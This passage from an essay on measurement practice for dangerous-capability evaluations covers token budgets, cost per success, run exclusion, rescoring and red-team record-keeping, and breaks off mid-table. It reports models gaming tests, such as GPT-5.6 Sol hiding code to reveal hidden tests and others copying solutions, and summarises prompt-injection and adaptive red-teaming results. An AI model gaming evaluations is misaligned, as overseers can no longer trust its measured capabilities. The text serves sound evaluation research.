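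In this example, about 86% of the variance comes from differences between tasks. Running the same tasks ten times as often, for 2,000 runs in all, would narrow the interval only to 24–46%. Doubling the number of tasks, with five runs of each, would narrow it to about 27–43% with only 400 runs. Evaluators who can write more tasks should usually do that before adding runs, unless they need the extra runs to estimate pass@k.

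Sometimes the claim is only about these 40 tasks, for instance when they are copies of the 40 systems that a company wants to protect. Differences between tasks then add no uncertainty, because the evaluators have tested every task they care about. The margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so the pooled interval is too wide for this claim, although it is too narrow for the other one.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that their formula treats the tasks as independent draws from a wider population. Evaluators rarely choose tasks that way, and five tasks built on the same flawed program count as closer to one independent task than to five. More runs can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. The Last Ones is the extreme case, since results from a single network can't show how much success varies between networks. The interval of 7% to 65% applies only to that network.

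For more complicated results, evaluators can resample tasks at random and then resample runs within each task. AISI did this 1,000 times for its estimates of time horizons. The spread of the resulting estimates gives the interval.

### One cap for every model, or the highest useful budget

AISI uses small and large token budgets for different purposes. When it estimates how time horizons have changed across successive models, it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do, but the limit makes their results comparable with those of older ones. AISI also needs the limit to calculate a horizon for the latest models, which otherwise succeed too often at the longest tasks. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

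Evaluators who want larger budgets reply that a fixed cap underestimates newer models the most. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in line with the time it would take a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have the best chance of completing those. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Someone who used the capped trend to predict when models would become dangerous would therefore predict too late a date.

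The argument for large budgets is stronger when the claim is about what a determined attacker could do, because a limit that saves the evaluator a few dollars per run wouldn't stop a criminal from spending more. Results at small budgets are still worth reporting, because many more people could use a model that can break into a network for fifty cents than one that needs $500. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to cover both large budgets, to assess well-resourced actors, and small ones, to assess accessibility.

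The highest useful token budget is hard to identify before testing. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model still solves additional tasks when given more tokens. Until such a method exists, evaluators can choose the largest budget that the attacker described in their claim could afford, or the largest they can afford themselves, and report which of the two they used.

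One set of long runs can provide scores at both a high and a low budget. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on the Cybench hacking exercises with a limit of $2.10 per run, then recalculated the scores as if the limit had been $0.80. At the lower limit, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74% to 56%, but GPT-5.5 fell only from 94% to 91.5%. Each comparison uses the same runs, so random variation between separate sets of runs can't explain the difference. The method works because the agents didn't know their budgets. An agent that knew it had only $0.80 to spend might have worked differently from the start.

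A report on the invented test could then say, "Configuration C succeeded in 21% of runs within 2.5 million tokens, 30% within 10 million and 38% within 50 million. Three of the 100 runs first succeeded after 25 million tokens. The model did not know its limit." Readers can use the 21% figure to compare C with last year's model. Those worried about a patient attacker can use the 38% figure and see that the score was still rising.

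### Cost per success

The cost to an attacker of one successful attack is often easier to interpret than a token count. AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular called cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. The total includes failed runs because an attacker would have to pay for them too.

Suppose evaluators make twenty runs at one hard task, at a price of $1 per million tokens. They could calculate the cost per success at several limits from the same runs:

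| Limit per run (tokens) | Successful runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | $99 | $99 |
| 10 million | 4 | $188 | $47 |
| 20 million | 8 | $328 | $41 |
| 50 million | 10 | $658 | $66 |

At the smallest limit, nearly all the money is spent on runs that stop too early. At the largest, much of it is spent on runs in which the model has made a fatal mistake or is following a useless lead. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget that captures most of a model's capability without wasting money.

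This is sensible advice for evaluators with limited funds, but it can mislead in a safety decision. In the table, the lowest cost is at 20 million tokens, where the success rate is 40%. An evaluator who stopped there would miss that the rate reaches 50% with longer runs, and an attacker who expects to steal $100,000 won't care about an extra $25. When evaluators combine several tasks, the lowest cost is also an average across them. Some tasks may need more than 20 million tokens every time, and an attacker who always restarts at that limit will never solve them.

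A model that refuses most tasks can have a low cost per success because refusals cost almost nothing. Kassianik and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.42 per solved challenge, the lowest of any model in their main comparison, while GPT-5.5 cost $1.16. But Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved only 9.4% of the challenges, against 94.1% for GPT-5.5. After OpenAI verified the account the researchers were using, Sol scored 87.2%, though they caution that other things may have changed between the two sets of runs. Reports need to give the success rate and the number of refusals next to the cost.

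Reports also need to define cost per success. Kassianik and colleagues ran each challenge three times and divided the total cost by the average number of challenges solved per round. One round of 39 runs, each limited to $2.10, could cost at most $81.90, so the $94.58 total for Opus 4.8 seems to cover all three rounds. If so, their figures are about three times what Irregular's definition would give, and GPT-5.5 cost about $0.39 per successful run.

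### Raising the budget midway

Evaluators often discover that a token limit is too low when runs hit it. Suppose they run a model once on each of twenty tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens. It succeeds on six, stops by itself without succeeding on five, and hits the limit on nine. They decide to raise the limit to 50 million.

If their software saved the state of the nine unfinished runs, they can continue those runs. The result is the same as if the limit had been 50 million tokens from the start, because the other eleven runs had already ended. This holds only if the model didn't know about the original limit and hadn't begun to hurry as it approached.

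Restarting the nine runs, unlike continuing them, gives the model a second attempt at those tasks, which will tend to raise the score even if the extra tokens are useless. Evaluators who can't continue the old runs should start new runs on all twenty tasks. Either way, evaluators should report the scores at 10 million and 50 million tokens side by side and add a dated amendment to the plan.

A developer whose model scores just below a threshold may prefer not to raise the token limit. Setting a rule before testing for when to raise it, based on the share of runs that hit the limit, removes that choice. The same rule should apply to every model in a comparison. Otherwise, the model with the longest runs will look the most dangerous partly because its runs were longer.

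Sometimes evaluators can extend only some of the runs to a larger token budget, so the later part of the curve averages fewer runs than the earlier part. In AISI's chart of progress through The Last Ones, the lines for Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million. If the five longer runs happened to be the better ones, a line could jump at 10 million even if the model made no progress there. AISI marks that point with a dashed line and gives the number of runs on each side.

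## Reporting changes to tasks, excluded runs and scoring rules

Evaluators can change a success rate without changing the configuration. Dropping a task or a run changes the denominator, and a new scoring rule changes how many runs count as successes. These changes often correct real mistakes, but evaluators usually make them after seeing which runs failed, so the corrections can bias the score even when everyone is honest.

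### What the rate covers after the tasks change

Suppose evaluators run a model once on each of 40 tasks and it solves 12, or 30%. They then discover that eight of the failed tasks were impossible because a server in the test network never started. Dropping those tasks is fair, since no model could have solved them, and it raises the rate to 12 out of 32, or 37.5%. But tasks with many connected machines are probably both harder and more likely to break, so the remaining tasks may be easier on average, and the new rate may overstate how well the model would have done if all 40 had worked. The report should give the original number of tasks, the rule for calling a task broken, and the rate with and without the dropped tasks.

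Evaluators also add tasks when a model solves nearly everything, as OpenAI did after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Suppose a model solves 38 of 40 old tasks and 10 of 40 new, harder ones. The pooled rate is 60%, but it would have been about 43% if the evaluators had written 120 new tasks of the same difficulty. The report should give the two rates separately because the pooled rate depends on how many hard tasks the evaluators had time to write. It should also state whether they tried out draft tasks on the model, since keeping only the drafts it failed would guarantee a low score.

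When a test is too long to run in full, a random sample of its tasks gives a less precise estimate of the same rate, but restricting the sample to certain tasks changes the rate being estimated. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how often coding benchmarks accept wrong solutions. From the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, they drew 150 at random within each programming language, but only from tasks that at least one AI agent on the leaderboard had passed. This suited their purpose, because a solution must pass to be wrongly accepted. Stricter tests lowered the agents' scores on the sample by 16.5 percentage points on average. The drop across all 731 tasks would probably be smaller, because scores can't fall on tasks that no agent passed. Readers can infer this because the paper states the sampling rule.

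Evaluators may also rewrite the tasks they borrow. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information using tasks from seven public datasets and ten written in Kenya. They list how many tasks came from each dataset, from 4 to 32, and how they adapted them. For example, they turned requests for instructions into requests to carry out the act, and built new tools where the originals relied on websites. Success rates on the adapted tasks aren't comparable with published scores on the original datasets, even where the wording barely changed.

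### Choosing tasks by difficulty

If evaluators give a model mostly hard tasks, its raw success rate will understate how it would do on the full set. They can correct for this when they know each task's chance of being selected. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, describes using weights or sampling probabilities to do this.

For instance, a task set might contain 80 ordinary tasks and 20 hard ones. The evaluators draw ten of each at random, and the model solves five ordinary tasks and one hard one. The raw success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. But ordinary tasks make up 80% of the full set, so the estimated success rate for the full set is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

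Computerised adaptive testing goes further and chooses each question in response to earlier answers. It requires a bank of questions whose difficulty is already known. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the simplest statistical model behind it, in which a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to medical questions, follows these steps:

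1. Pick the first question at random.
2. After each answer, re-estimate θ from all the answers so far.
3. Ask the unused question that would be most informative at the current estimate.
4. Stop when the standard error of the estimate falls below a preset limit.

In the simple model, a question provides a²P(1 − P) of information, which is greatest when P is 50%. With a = 1, a question that matches the tested model's ability provides 0.25. A question two units easier, which the tested model would answer correctly 88% of the time, provides about 0.10.

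Such a test gives stronger models harder questions, so weak and strong models both get about half of their questions right, and the raw success rate is nearly useless. Evaluators instead use a model's estimated ability to calculate its expected score on the whole question bank. If half of the bank has a difficulty of 0 and half has a difficulty of 2, a model with an ability of 0 should score 31% and one with an ability of 2 should score 69%.

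This estimate is valid because the selection rule uses only the recorded answers and the known difficulties. Once the calculation includes those, the choice of the next question adds no further information about the model's ability. The evaluators can therefore treat the questions as if they had chosen them all in advance.

Evaluators who improvise their choice of tasks usually don't know how difficult each task is. If nobody has measured the difficulty of a hacking task written last week, a 30% success rate might mean that the model is weak or that the task is hard. An evaluator who picks the next task by judgement also relies on information that never enters the calculation, such as a transcript in which the model came close or a trial run that nobody counted. The decision to stop can add further bias, because an improvised test might end when the score falls below the developer's threshold,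 whereas an adaptive test ends when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value.

Few dangerous-capability evaluations could use the full method today. Measuring difficulty requires results from many models on many tasks, and evaluators often have a few dozen tasks that only a handful of models can attempt. Randomly sampling tasks within groups of similar difficulty is more realistic.

### Checking only the failures

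A search for broken tasks naturally starts with the ones that models fail. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which software tests check whether a model's code change is correct. Experts had already chosen those 500 from 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each task.

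They found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests depended on details of the code that the task didn't require. One test, for example, loaded a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

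The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may also have flaws. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) consider the audit informative about how tests go wrong, but say that estimating how common the flaws are across the whole benchmark would require a representative sample.

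The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass. OpenAI left out the tasks that models seem to solve reliably, and a test that accepts wrong answers tends to appear among those tasks because it counts failures as successes. Tests that reject correct answers tend to appear instead among the tasks that models often fail.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found many errors among results scored as successes. They took three coding tools' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and ran all of the software developers' own tests on them, instead of only the test files the benchmark uses. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. The researchers estimate that this and other weaknesses inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

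Yu and colleagues generated stricter tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. About 20% of the patches (2,184) failed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the program had to convert a password to text before using it, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong patches passed.

Stricter tests can reject correct solutions. Yu and colleagues found that the tests they had added for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on peculiarities of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests. Even careful reviewers often can't tell whether a patch is correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The share of incorrect patches in that sample could therefore be between 29% and 95%.

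Evaluators can avoid a one-sided correction by checking random samples of both successes and failures. Suppose a test has 30 successes and 70 failures. Reviewers read 20 of each and find that two of the failures should have passed and four of the successes should have failed. At those rates, about seven of the 70 failures and six of the 30 successes would have been scored wrongly, so the corrected success rate is 31%. Checking only failures would have given 37%, and checking only successes would have given 24%.

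Likewise, evaluators who drop a flawed task have to drop any success on it too. Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a score of 80%. If it failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed, dropping them would raise its score to 96%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes it apparently remembered from training. If 31 of the 400 successes came from flawed tasks, dropping all 82 would raise the score only to 88%.

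OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, for both kinds of error. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass. The figure for the agents was 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

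This audit examined only flagged tasks closely, so it would still miss any flaw that the filter overlooked. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who had audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The benchmark also had a problem that appeared only in successful runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change history.

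### Excluding and repeating runs

Individual runs can go wrong even when the task is sound. METR classifies failures as spurious, real or a tradeoff, based on how easily they could be fixed. This classification also determines what evaluators may do when a failure occurs in the final test.

When a failure is spurious, METR lets evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, correct it by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Evaluators leave real failures as they are. They can treat a tradeoff as either spurious or real, but they have to decide during development. METR counts every software bug as spurious, including a token limit set too low by mistake. To judge whether a failure caused by the model's behaviour is spurious, METR looks for a mistake that recurs in the same direction and that an attentive person could spot and correct without special expertise.

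Counting a spurious failure as a success is the riskiest option for reporting a success rate, because a model that refused at the first step might have failed at the tenth. The result is an upper limit on the model's success rate after the fix, which can be useful for a rule-out claim. To estimate how often the model succeeds, evaluators need to run the repaired task.

METR adds that evaluators should not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score. If removing or redoing runs significantly lowers the score, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Without this rule, a developer who wants to stay below a threshold could find a technical excuse to discard successful runs.

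Rerunning failed attempts can overstate a model's success rate. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success per run, and evaluators rerun each failure up to twice. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, so on 20 such tasks they would expect about 13 successes instead of 6. The 66% is a correct pass@3, but reporting it as the result of single runs would more than double the success rate. METR permits reruns only after spurious failures and suggests that a third party read the transcripts, which would prevent evaluators from simply rerunning every failure. But an evaluator who searches a failed transcript long enough will often find something that looks like a bug and seems to justify a rerun.

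Rerunning only failed runs can inflate the success rate even when evaluators have an honest reason for each rerun. Suppose 30% of runs succeed, and a harmless network warning appears in 20% of runs, whether they succeed or fail. Evaluators who look for the warning only in failed runs will rerun 14 of every 100 runs. About four of those reruns will succeed, which raises the success rate to about 34%. If they rerun every run with the warning, including successes, the expected rate stays at 30%.

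A better rule for estimating a rate is therefore to define faults in advance, have software or a person who doesn't know the outcome check every run for them, rerun the faulty runs, and keep the new results whatever they are. This sometimes lowers the score, and a significant drop would count as a warning sign under METR's rule. Evaluators can address that suspicion by publishing the original results and the list of faults.

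METR's guidelines allow corrections to false successes, but on stricter terms, because evaluators might otherwise dismiss inconvenient successes as spurious. They may alter and rerun a task only if its code clearly departs from its specification, or if repeating the human trial shows that the task has become significantly easier. To exclude a task because the model memorised the solution, evaluators need more specific evidence than a surprisingly high score, such as long verbatim quotations from a published answer.

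Whatever the rule for excluding runs, a report should say how many runs started, how many finished, how many broke down and how many were repeated. If 100 runs include 30 successes, 60 failures and 10 breakdowns, the success rate is 30% if breakdowns count as failures, 33% if they are excluded and 40% if all ten would have succeeded. Reporting the range from 30% to 40% requires no assumption about how those ten runs would have ended.

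A single report can use different denominators for different rates. Seah and colleagues use the label "NA" for a run that nobody can judge, for example because of a technical failure. Their definitions include these runs in the denominator of the pass rate but exclude them from the denominator of the rate of disagreement between human and AI graders. With 60 passes, 20 fails and 20 NA runs, the pass rate is 60%, but it would be 75% if the NA runs were excluded. In their exercise, a pass means that the model behaved safely, so including NA runs makes the model look less safe. In a test of hacking ability, where a pass means that the model completed the task, including them makes it look less dangerous.

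### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can't classify a failure without knowing what happened in the run. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, with ten attempts per model at each of 71 hacking tasks. It labelled the models by developer (A or B) and age. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

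The model B4 refused to do the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typically refused through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to enter variants of an apology. The scoring software recorded these runs as ordinary failures. AISI called this a serious fault and said it could not comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it had not attempted. B5 refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% of them contained a warning that the request had violated the developer's usage policy.

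AISI's scaffold was also designed for models to use a tool in every message, but B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75% of theirs. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account, adds that two agents did so in fewer than 50%. Each message without a tool call triggered an automatic prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the model's working memory. Some models also gave up on difficult tasks and asked the user for help. Although AISI had set reasoning effort to high, the reasoning models from developer A hardly used their reasoning mode.

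AISI acknowledges that it is unclear how much these problems lowered the scores. If a model succeeds in 14% of all its runs and refuses in 30%, it succeeds in 20% of the runs it attempts. But if it refuses mainly the hardest tasks, its overall success rate would rise to less than 20% if it stopped refusing.

AISI manually reviewed only failed runs, from ten tasks, so like OpenAI's first audit, its review could not find problems in successful runs. The automated checks were broader. They showed, for instance, that no run had ended after a single message from the model. Such a run could have indicated a lucky guess or a broken grader. AISI also had another language model search runs on ten solved and ten unsolved tasks for statements such as refusals. Searching 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so searching all 6,390 would have cost at most around £2,100.

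AISI recommends that evaluators publish the results of these checks. The number of transcripts they read matters as much as what they found. If they read 60 randomly chosen successful runs and find no shortcuts, shortcuts could still account for almost 5% of successes. Evaluators could write, "We read 60 random successes and 60 random failures, and found no shortcuts and seven refusals."

### One set of runs, three scores

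Scoring software can contain errors too, and fixing them after the test often takes little work because evaluators can rescore the saved output. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, a fix to the program that reads test logs changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified, though the patches themselves were the same. Evaluators who correct a scorer should apply the new version to every run, including those of other models in the comparison, and publish the old scores beside the new ones.

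Choosing a score is much harder when people disagree about what should count as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

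METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and it had few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or more.

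Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated rests on a different assumption. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, although it may just have found a quicker way. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved the task honestly, or that the shortcut would work just as well outside the test. Discarding them assumes that without cheating the model would have succeeded as often as it did in its other runs at similar tasks.

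For a claim about software engineering, I would expect the truth to lie somewhere between the extremes.

A model's cheating is itself evidence about its hacking ability, because getting around the rules of a test environment takes some of the same skills as breaking into a computer.

METR instead based its conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and it judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

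Evaluators can sometimes close the loophole and test again. A hidden answer that the model can read is arguably a clear bug of the kind METR's 2024 guidelines describe. After fixing it, evaluators should rerun every attempt at the task, because rerunning only the attempts with cheating would give the model extra chances at a task it had failed to solve honestly.

### Publishing every defensible score

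If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, readers would have seen a reasonable-looking figure with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. That interval covers chance variation under one scoring rule but not the uncertainty about which rule is right, which was larger in this case.

Statisticians call the alternative a multiverse analysis. Evaluators list the defensible options for each decision, calculate the result for every combination and publish all of them. Configuration C from the invented test can serve as an example. It succeeded in 22 of its 100 runs on the held-out tasks. Suppose a review finds that two tasks were broken, which accounts for ten of the failures. Six other failures came from infrastructure faults, and in four of the successes the model had found a solution file. There are two ways to treat the broken tasks, two ways to treat the faults and three ways to treat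 the shortcuts, so there are twelve results:

| Broken tasks and faulty runs | Shortcuts count as successes | Shortcuts count as failures | Shortcuts excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| Exclude faulty runs only | 23.4% | 19.1% | 20.0% |
| Drop broken tasks only | 24.4% | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Exclude both | 26.2% | 21.4% | 22.5% |

If the developer's threshold is 50%, none of these decisions affects whether the score crosses it. If the threshold is 25%, one combination crosses it, and that combination counts shortcuts as successes, so the evaluators should spend their remaining time on those four runs. A single published score would have hidden this, and a developer or critic could have chosen the score that suited their case.

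Eleven of the twelve results in the table are below the 25% threshold, but this doesn't mean the model is 92% likely to be below it, because the proportion depends on which options the evaluators listed. An evaluator could also add weak options to make the range look wide or the result look stable. Evaluators should therefore give a reason for each option and, as far as they can, list the options before the final test. With only 20 tasks, each result also has a sampling error larger than most of the differences in the table.

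Readers still need a main result, so the evaluators can name one scoring rule in the plan, report its score first and print the others beside it. For a rule-out claim, the highest defensible score has to be below the threshold. For a rule-in claim about a rate, the lowest defensible score has to be above it. If the scores fall on both sides of the threshold, as they would for GPT-5.6 Sol with a threshold of 100 hours, the evaluation is inconclusive.

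## Reporting red-team effort

A red-teamer searches for a way to make the model do something dangerous, and decides what to try next based on what just happened. Red teaming therefore lacks the fixed list of tasks and runs that lets evaluators recalculate a benchmark score under a dozen scoring rules. In scenario-based probing, AISI's experts test whether the model can help with specified steps of, for example, a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model can get. Both take so much expert time that AISI usually tests each scenario only once.

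Suppose an expert tries to get a model to help with a forbidden task. Her first 40 attempts fail, but she learns from them, and every later attempt succeeds. Her success rate would be 7% if she stopped after 43 attempts, 20% after 50, and 60% after 100, even though the model is the same. The chance that an attack would work was close to zero for her early attempts and close to 100% for her later ones, so none of these rates measures it.

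Twenty hacking tasks can roughly represent a wider set of similar tasks, but the expert's attempts aren't a sample of any wider set. The share of her attempts that succeeded depends on how fast she learned and when she stopped, as well as on the model.

Kaur therefore counts the whole search, or campaign, as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without knowing what the first expert learned. Treating the hundred attempts as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, which looks precise but rests on one person's search.

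### The same model with different searchers

Software can also search adaptively. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), short for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, describes a program that uses language models in three roles. A Challenger writes a test, the Target responds, and a Judge decides whether the Target failed. The program tests each of 12 risk categories once, then runs more of its tests in the categories where it has found failures. Some categories, such as refusing harmless requests, have little to do with danger, so many of the failures it counts wouldn't matter to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

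The researchers tested how much the searcher matters by keeping one Target, Kimi K2.6, and trying seven models in each of the other roles. Across the 49 pairings, Kimi's failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. When the same seven Judges scored Kimi's answers to a fixed set of prompts, the rate stayed between 0% and 5.5%.

The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the 49 results, and the choice of Judge for only 5.6%. The rest came from particular pairings or from chance, which the researchers couldn't separate because they ran each pairing once. Averaged over the Judges, the failure rate ranged from 12.7% with the least effective Challenger to 57.8% with the most effective, GPT-5.5. Kimi's 77% failure rate therefore reflects GPT-5.5's skill at writing tests at least as much as it reflects Kimi.

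The adaptive program found a higher failure rate than the fixed prompts for every Target that had both results. Zhang and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive only, so the ratio of the two rates can't be read as the benefit of adaptive testing. The program deliberately concentrates on weaknesses, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how common failures are. The two sets of tests may also differ in difficulty, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

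Concentrating tests in the categories where a model is weak can raise its overall failure rate a lot without any test becoming harder. Suppose a model fails half the tests in two of twelve categories and 2% of those in the other ten. If testers spread their tests evenly, the failure rate is 10%. If they put two-thirds of the tests into the two weak categories, as CART did after the opening rounds of one run, it is 34%. With the number of tests and failures in each category, readers could weight the categories equally and get back to 10%, but they couldn't correct for the Challenger writing better tests as it learns.

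Replaying the successful attacks against a second model also gives an unfair comparison. Those attacks are the ones that worked on the first model, so the second will tend to look safer even if it is equally vulnerable. Testers who want to compare two models need to search for attacks on each one separately, with the same searcher and the same budget.

### What to record about the search

A reader can interpret a finding only by knowing who looked for it, how, and for how long. For a hypothetical test of a model's safeguards, the record might look like this:

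| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Testers | Six: two network-security specialists and four people with general computing experience |
| Time | 120 hours in total, from 8 to 40 per person, excluding meetings |
| Attempts | 900, counting each new conversation as one attempt |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts, with no fine-tuning and no view of the model's hidden reasoning |
| Safeguards | All those planned for release, except that the developer didn't suspend the testers' accounts |
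| Carried over | Two testers had worked on the previous model and began with attacks that had succeeded against it |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 120 hours, whatever the findings |
| First success | After 31 hours of combined work, on attempt 212 |

The exception about accounts matters because a real customer who made 212 suspicious attempts might have lost access long before the one that worked.

Prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate how much access and safeguards can matter. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. VentureBeat reports that one attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time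 without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Knowledge carried over from earlier models can make a search look quicker than it was. If testers start with an attack that beat the last model and it works within ten minutes, the recorded time omits the months someone may have spent finding it. The ten-minute figure is right only for a criminal who can download the attack rather than having to invent it. CART labels each test by its origin, for example as a replayed case, an adaptation of one, or a new test invented by the Challenger. In one run, four of 41 tests drew on stored cases. Human teams could label their attempts the same way.

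The effort before the first success also shows how much the result depended on the number of tests run. In a CART run of 99 tests, the first failure came on the thirteenth, so a team that had stopped after twelve would have found none.

### Stopping at the first success

Testers often stop when an attack works, because they have shown that one exists. That is a good reason to stop, but stopping then distorts the success rate.

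Suppose that every attempt has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, and that testers report one success divided by the number of attempts, N. They have a 10% chance of succeeding immediately and reporting 100%. They have a 9% chance of succeeding on the second attempt and reporting 50%, and an 8.1% chance of succeeding on the third and reporting 33%. If p is the true rate, the average over all the possibilities is

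−p × ln(p) / (1 − p),

which is about 26% when p is 10%. Searches take ten attempts on average, but the very short ones produce such high rates that they pull up the average. The exaggeration is proportionally worse for rare failures. A true rate of 1% comes out at 4.7%, nearly five times too high.

Continuing to the second success before stopping reduces the average reported rate from 26% to 17%, and continuing to the third reduces it to 14%. A simple correction removes the rest of the bias. If testers stop at the r-th success, and r is at least 2, they should report

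(r − 1) / (N − 1).

The correction leaves out the last attempt because the stopping rule guarantees that it is a success. If testing stops at the third success, and that comes on attempt 21, the corrected rate is 2/20, or 10%, instead of 3/21, or 14%.

With r = 1, the formula gives zero however long the search took (or zero divided by zero if the first attempt succeeds). Testers who stop at the first success should therefore report the number of attempts and not estimate a rate. A first success on attempt 7 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 46%. They can also fix the number of attempts in advance and continue after a success, which makes the ordinary success rate unbiased.

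All of this assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. The correction would therefore suit a program that repeats one attack, but not the expert who failed 40 times and then succeeded three times in a row. For her it gives 2/42, or 4.8%, which was never her chance of success. Her chance changed during testing, so there is no single true rate for a formula to recover from her record.

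### Time to first success and discovery curves

When testers learn as they go, the time they take to succeed is more informative than the share of their attempts that work. Suppose ten testers work separately towards the same goal for up to 20 hours each. Seven succeed, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 14 and 18 hours, and three do not succeed in that time. Half of the testers had therefore succeeded within 9 hours and 70% within 20. Each tester counts as one campaign, so there are only ten campaigns and the 95% interval for the 70% is wide, from about 35% to 93%.

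The seven successful testers took 8.4 hours on average, but that figure is too low for testers in general because it leaves out the three who would have needed more than 20 hours. If a tester had dropped out after six hours without succeeding, the evaluators could have used the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique from medical statistics, to account for the missing time.

It would also be true that the first success came after two hours, but by then the ten people testing had spent 20 hours between them. The two-hour figure therefore describes ten criminals working in parallel better than one working alone.

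When testers are looking for many different weaknesses, a discovery curve is more useful. It plots the number of distinct findings against the total hours worked. Here are two invented models, each with twelve findings in 100 hours:

| Hours worked | Findings in model X | Findings in model Y |
|---|---|---|
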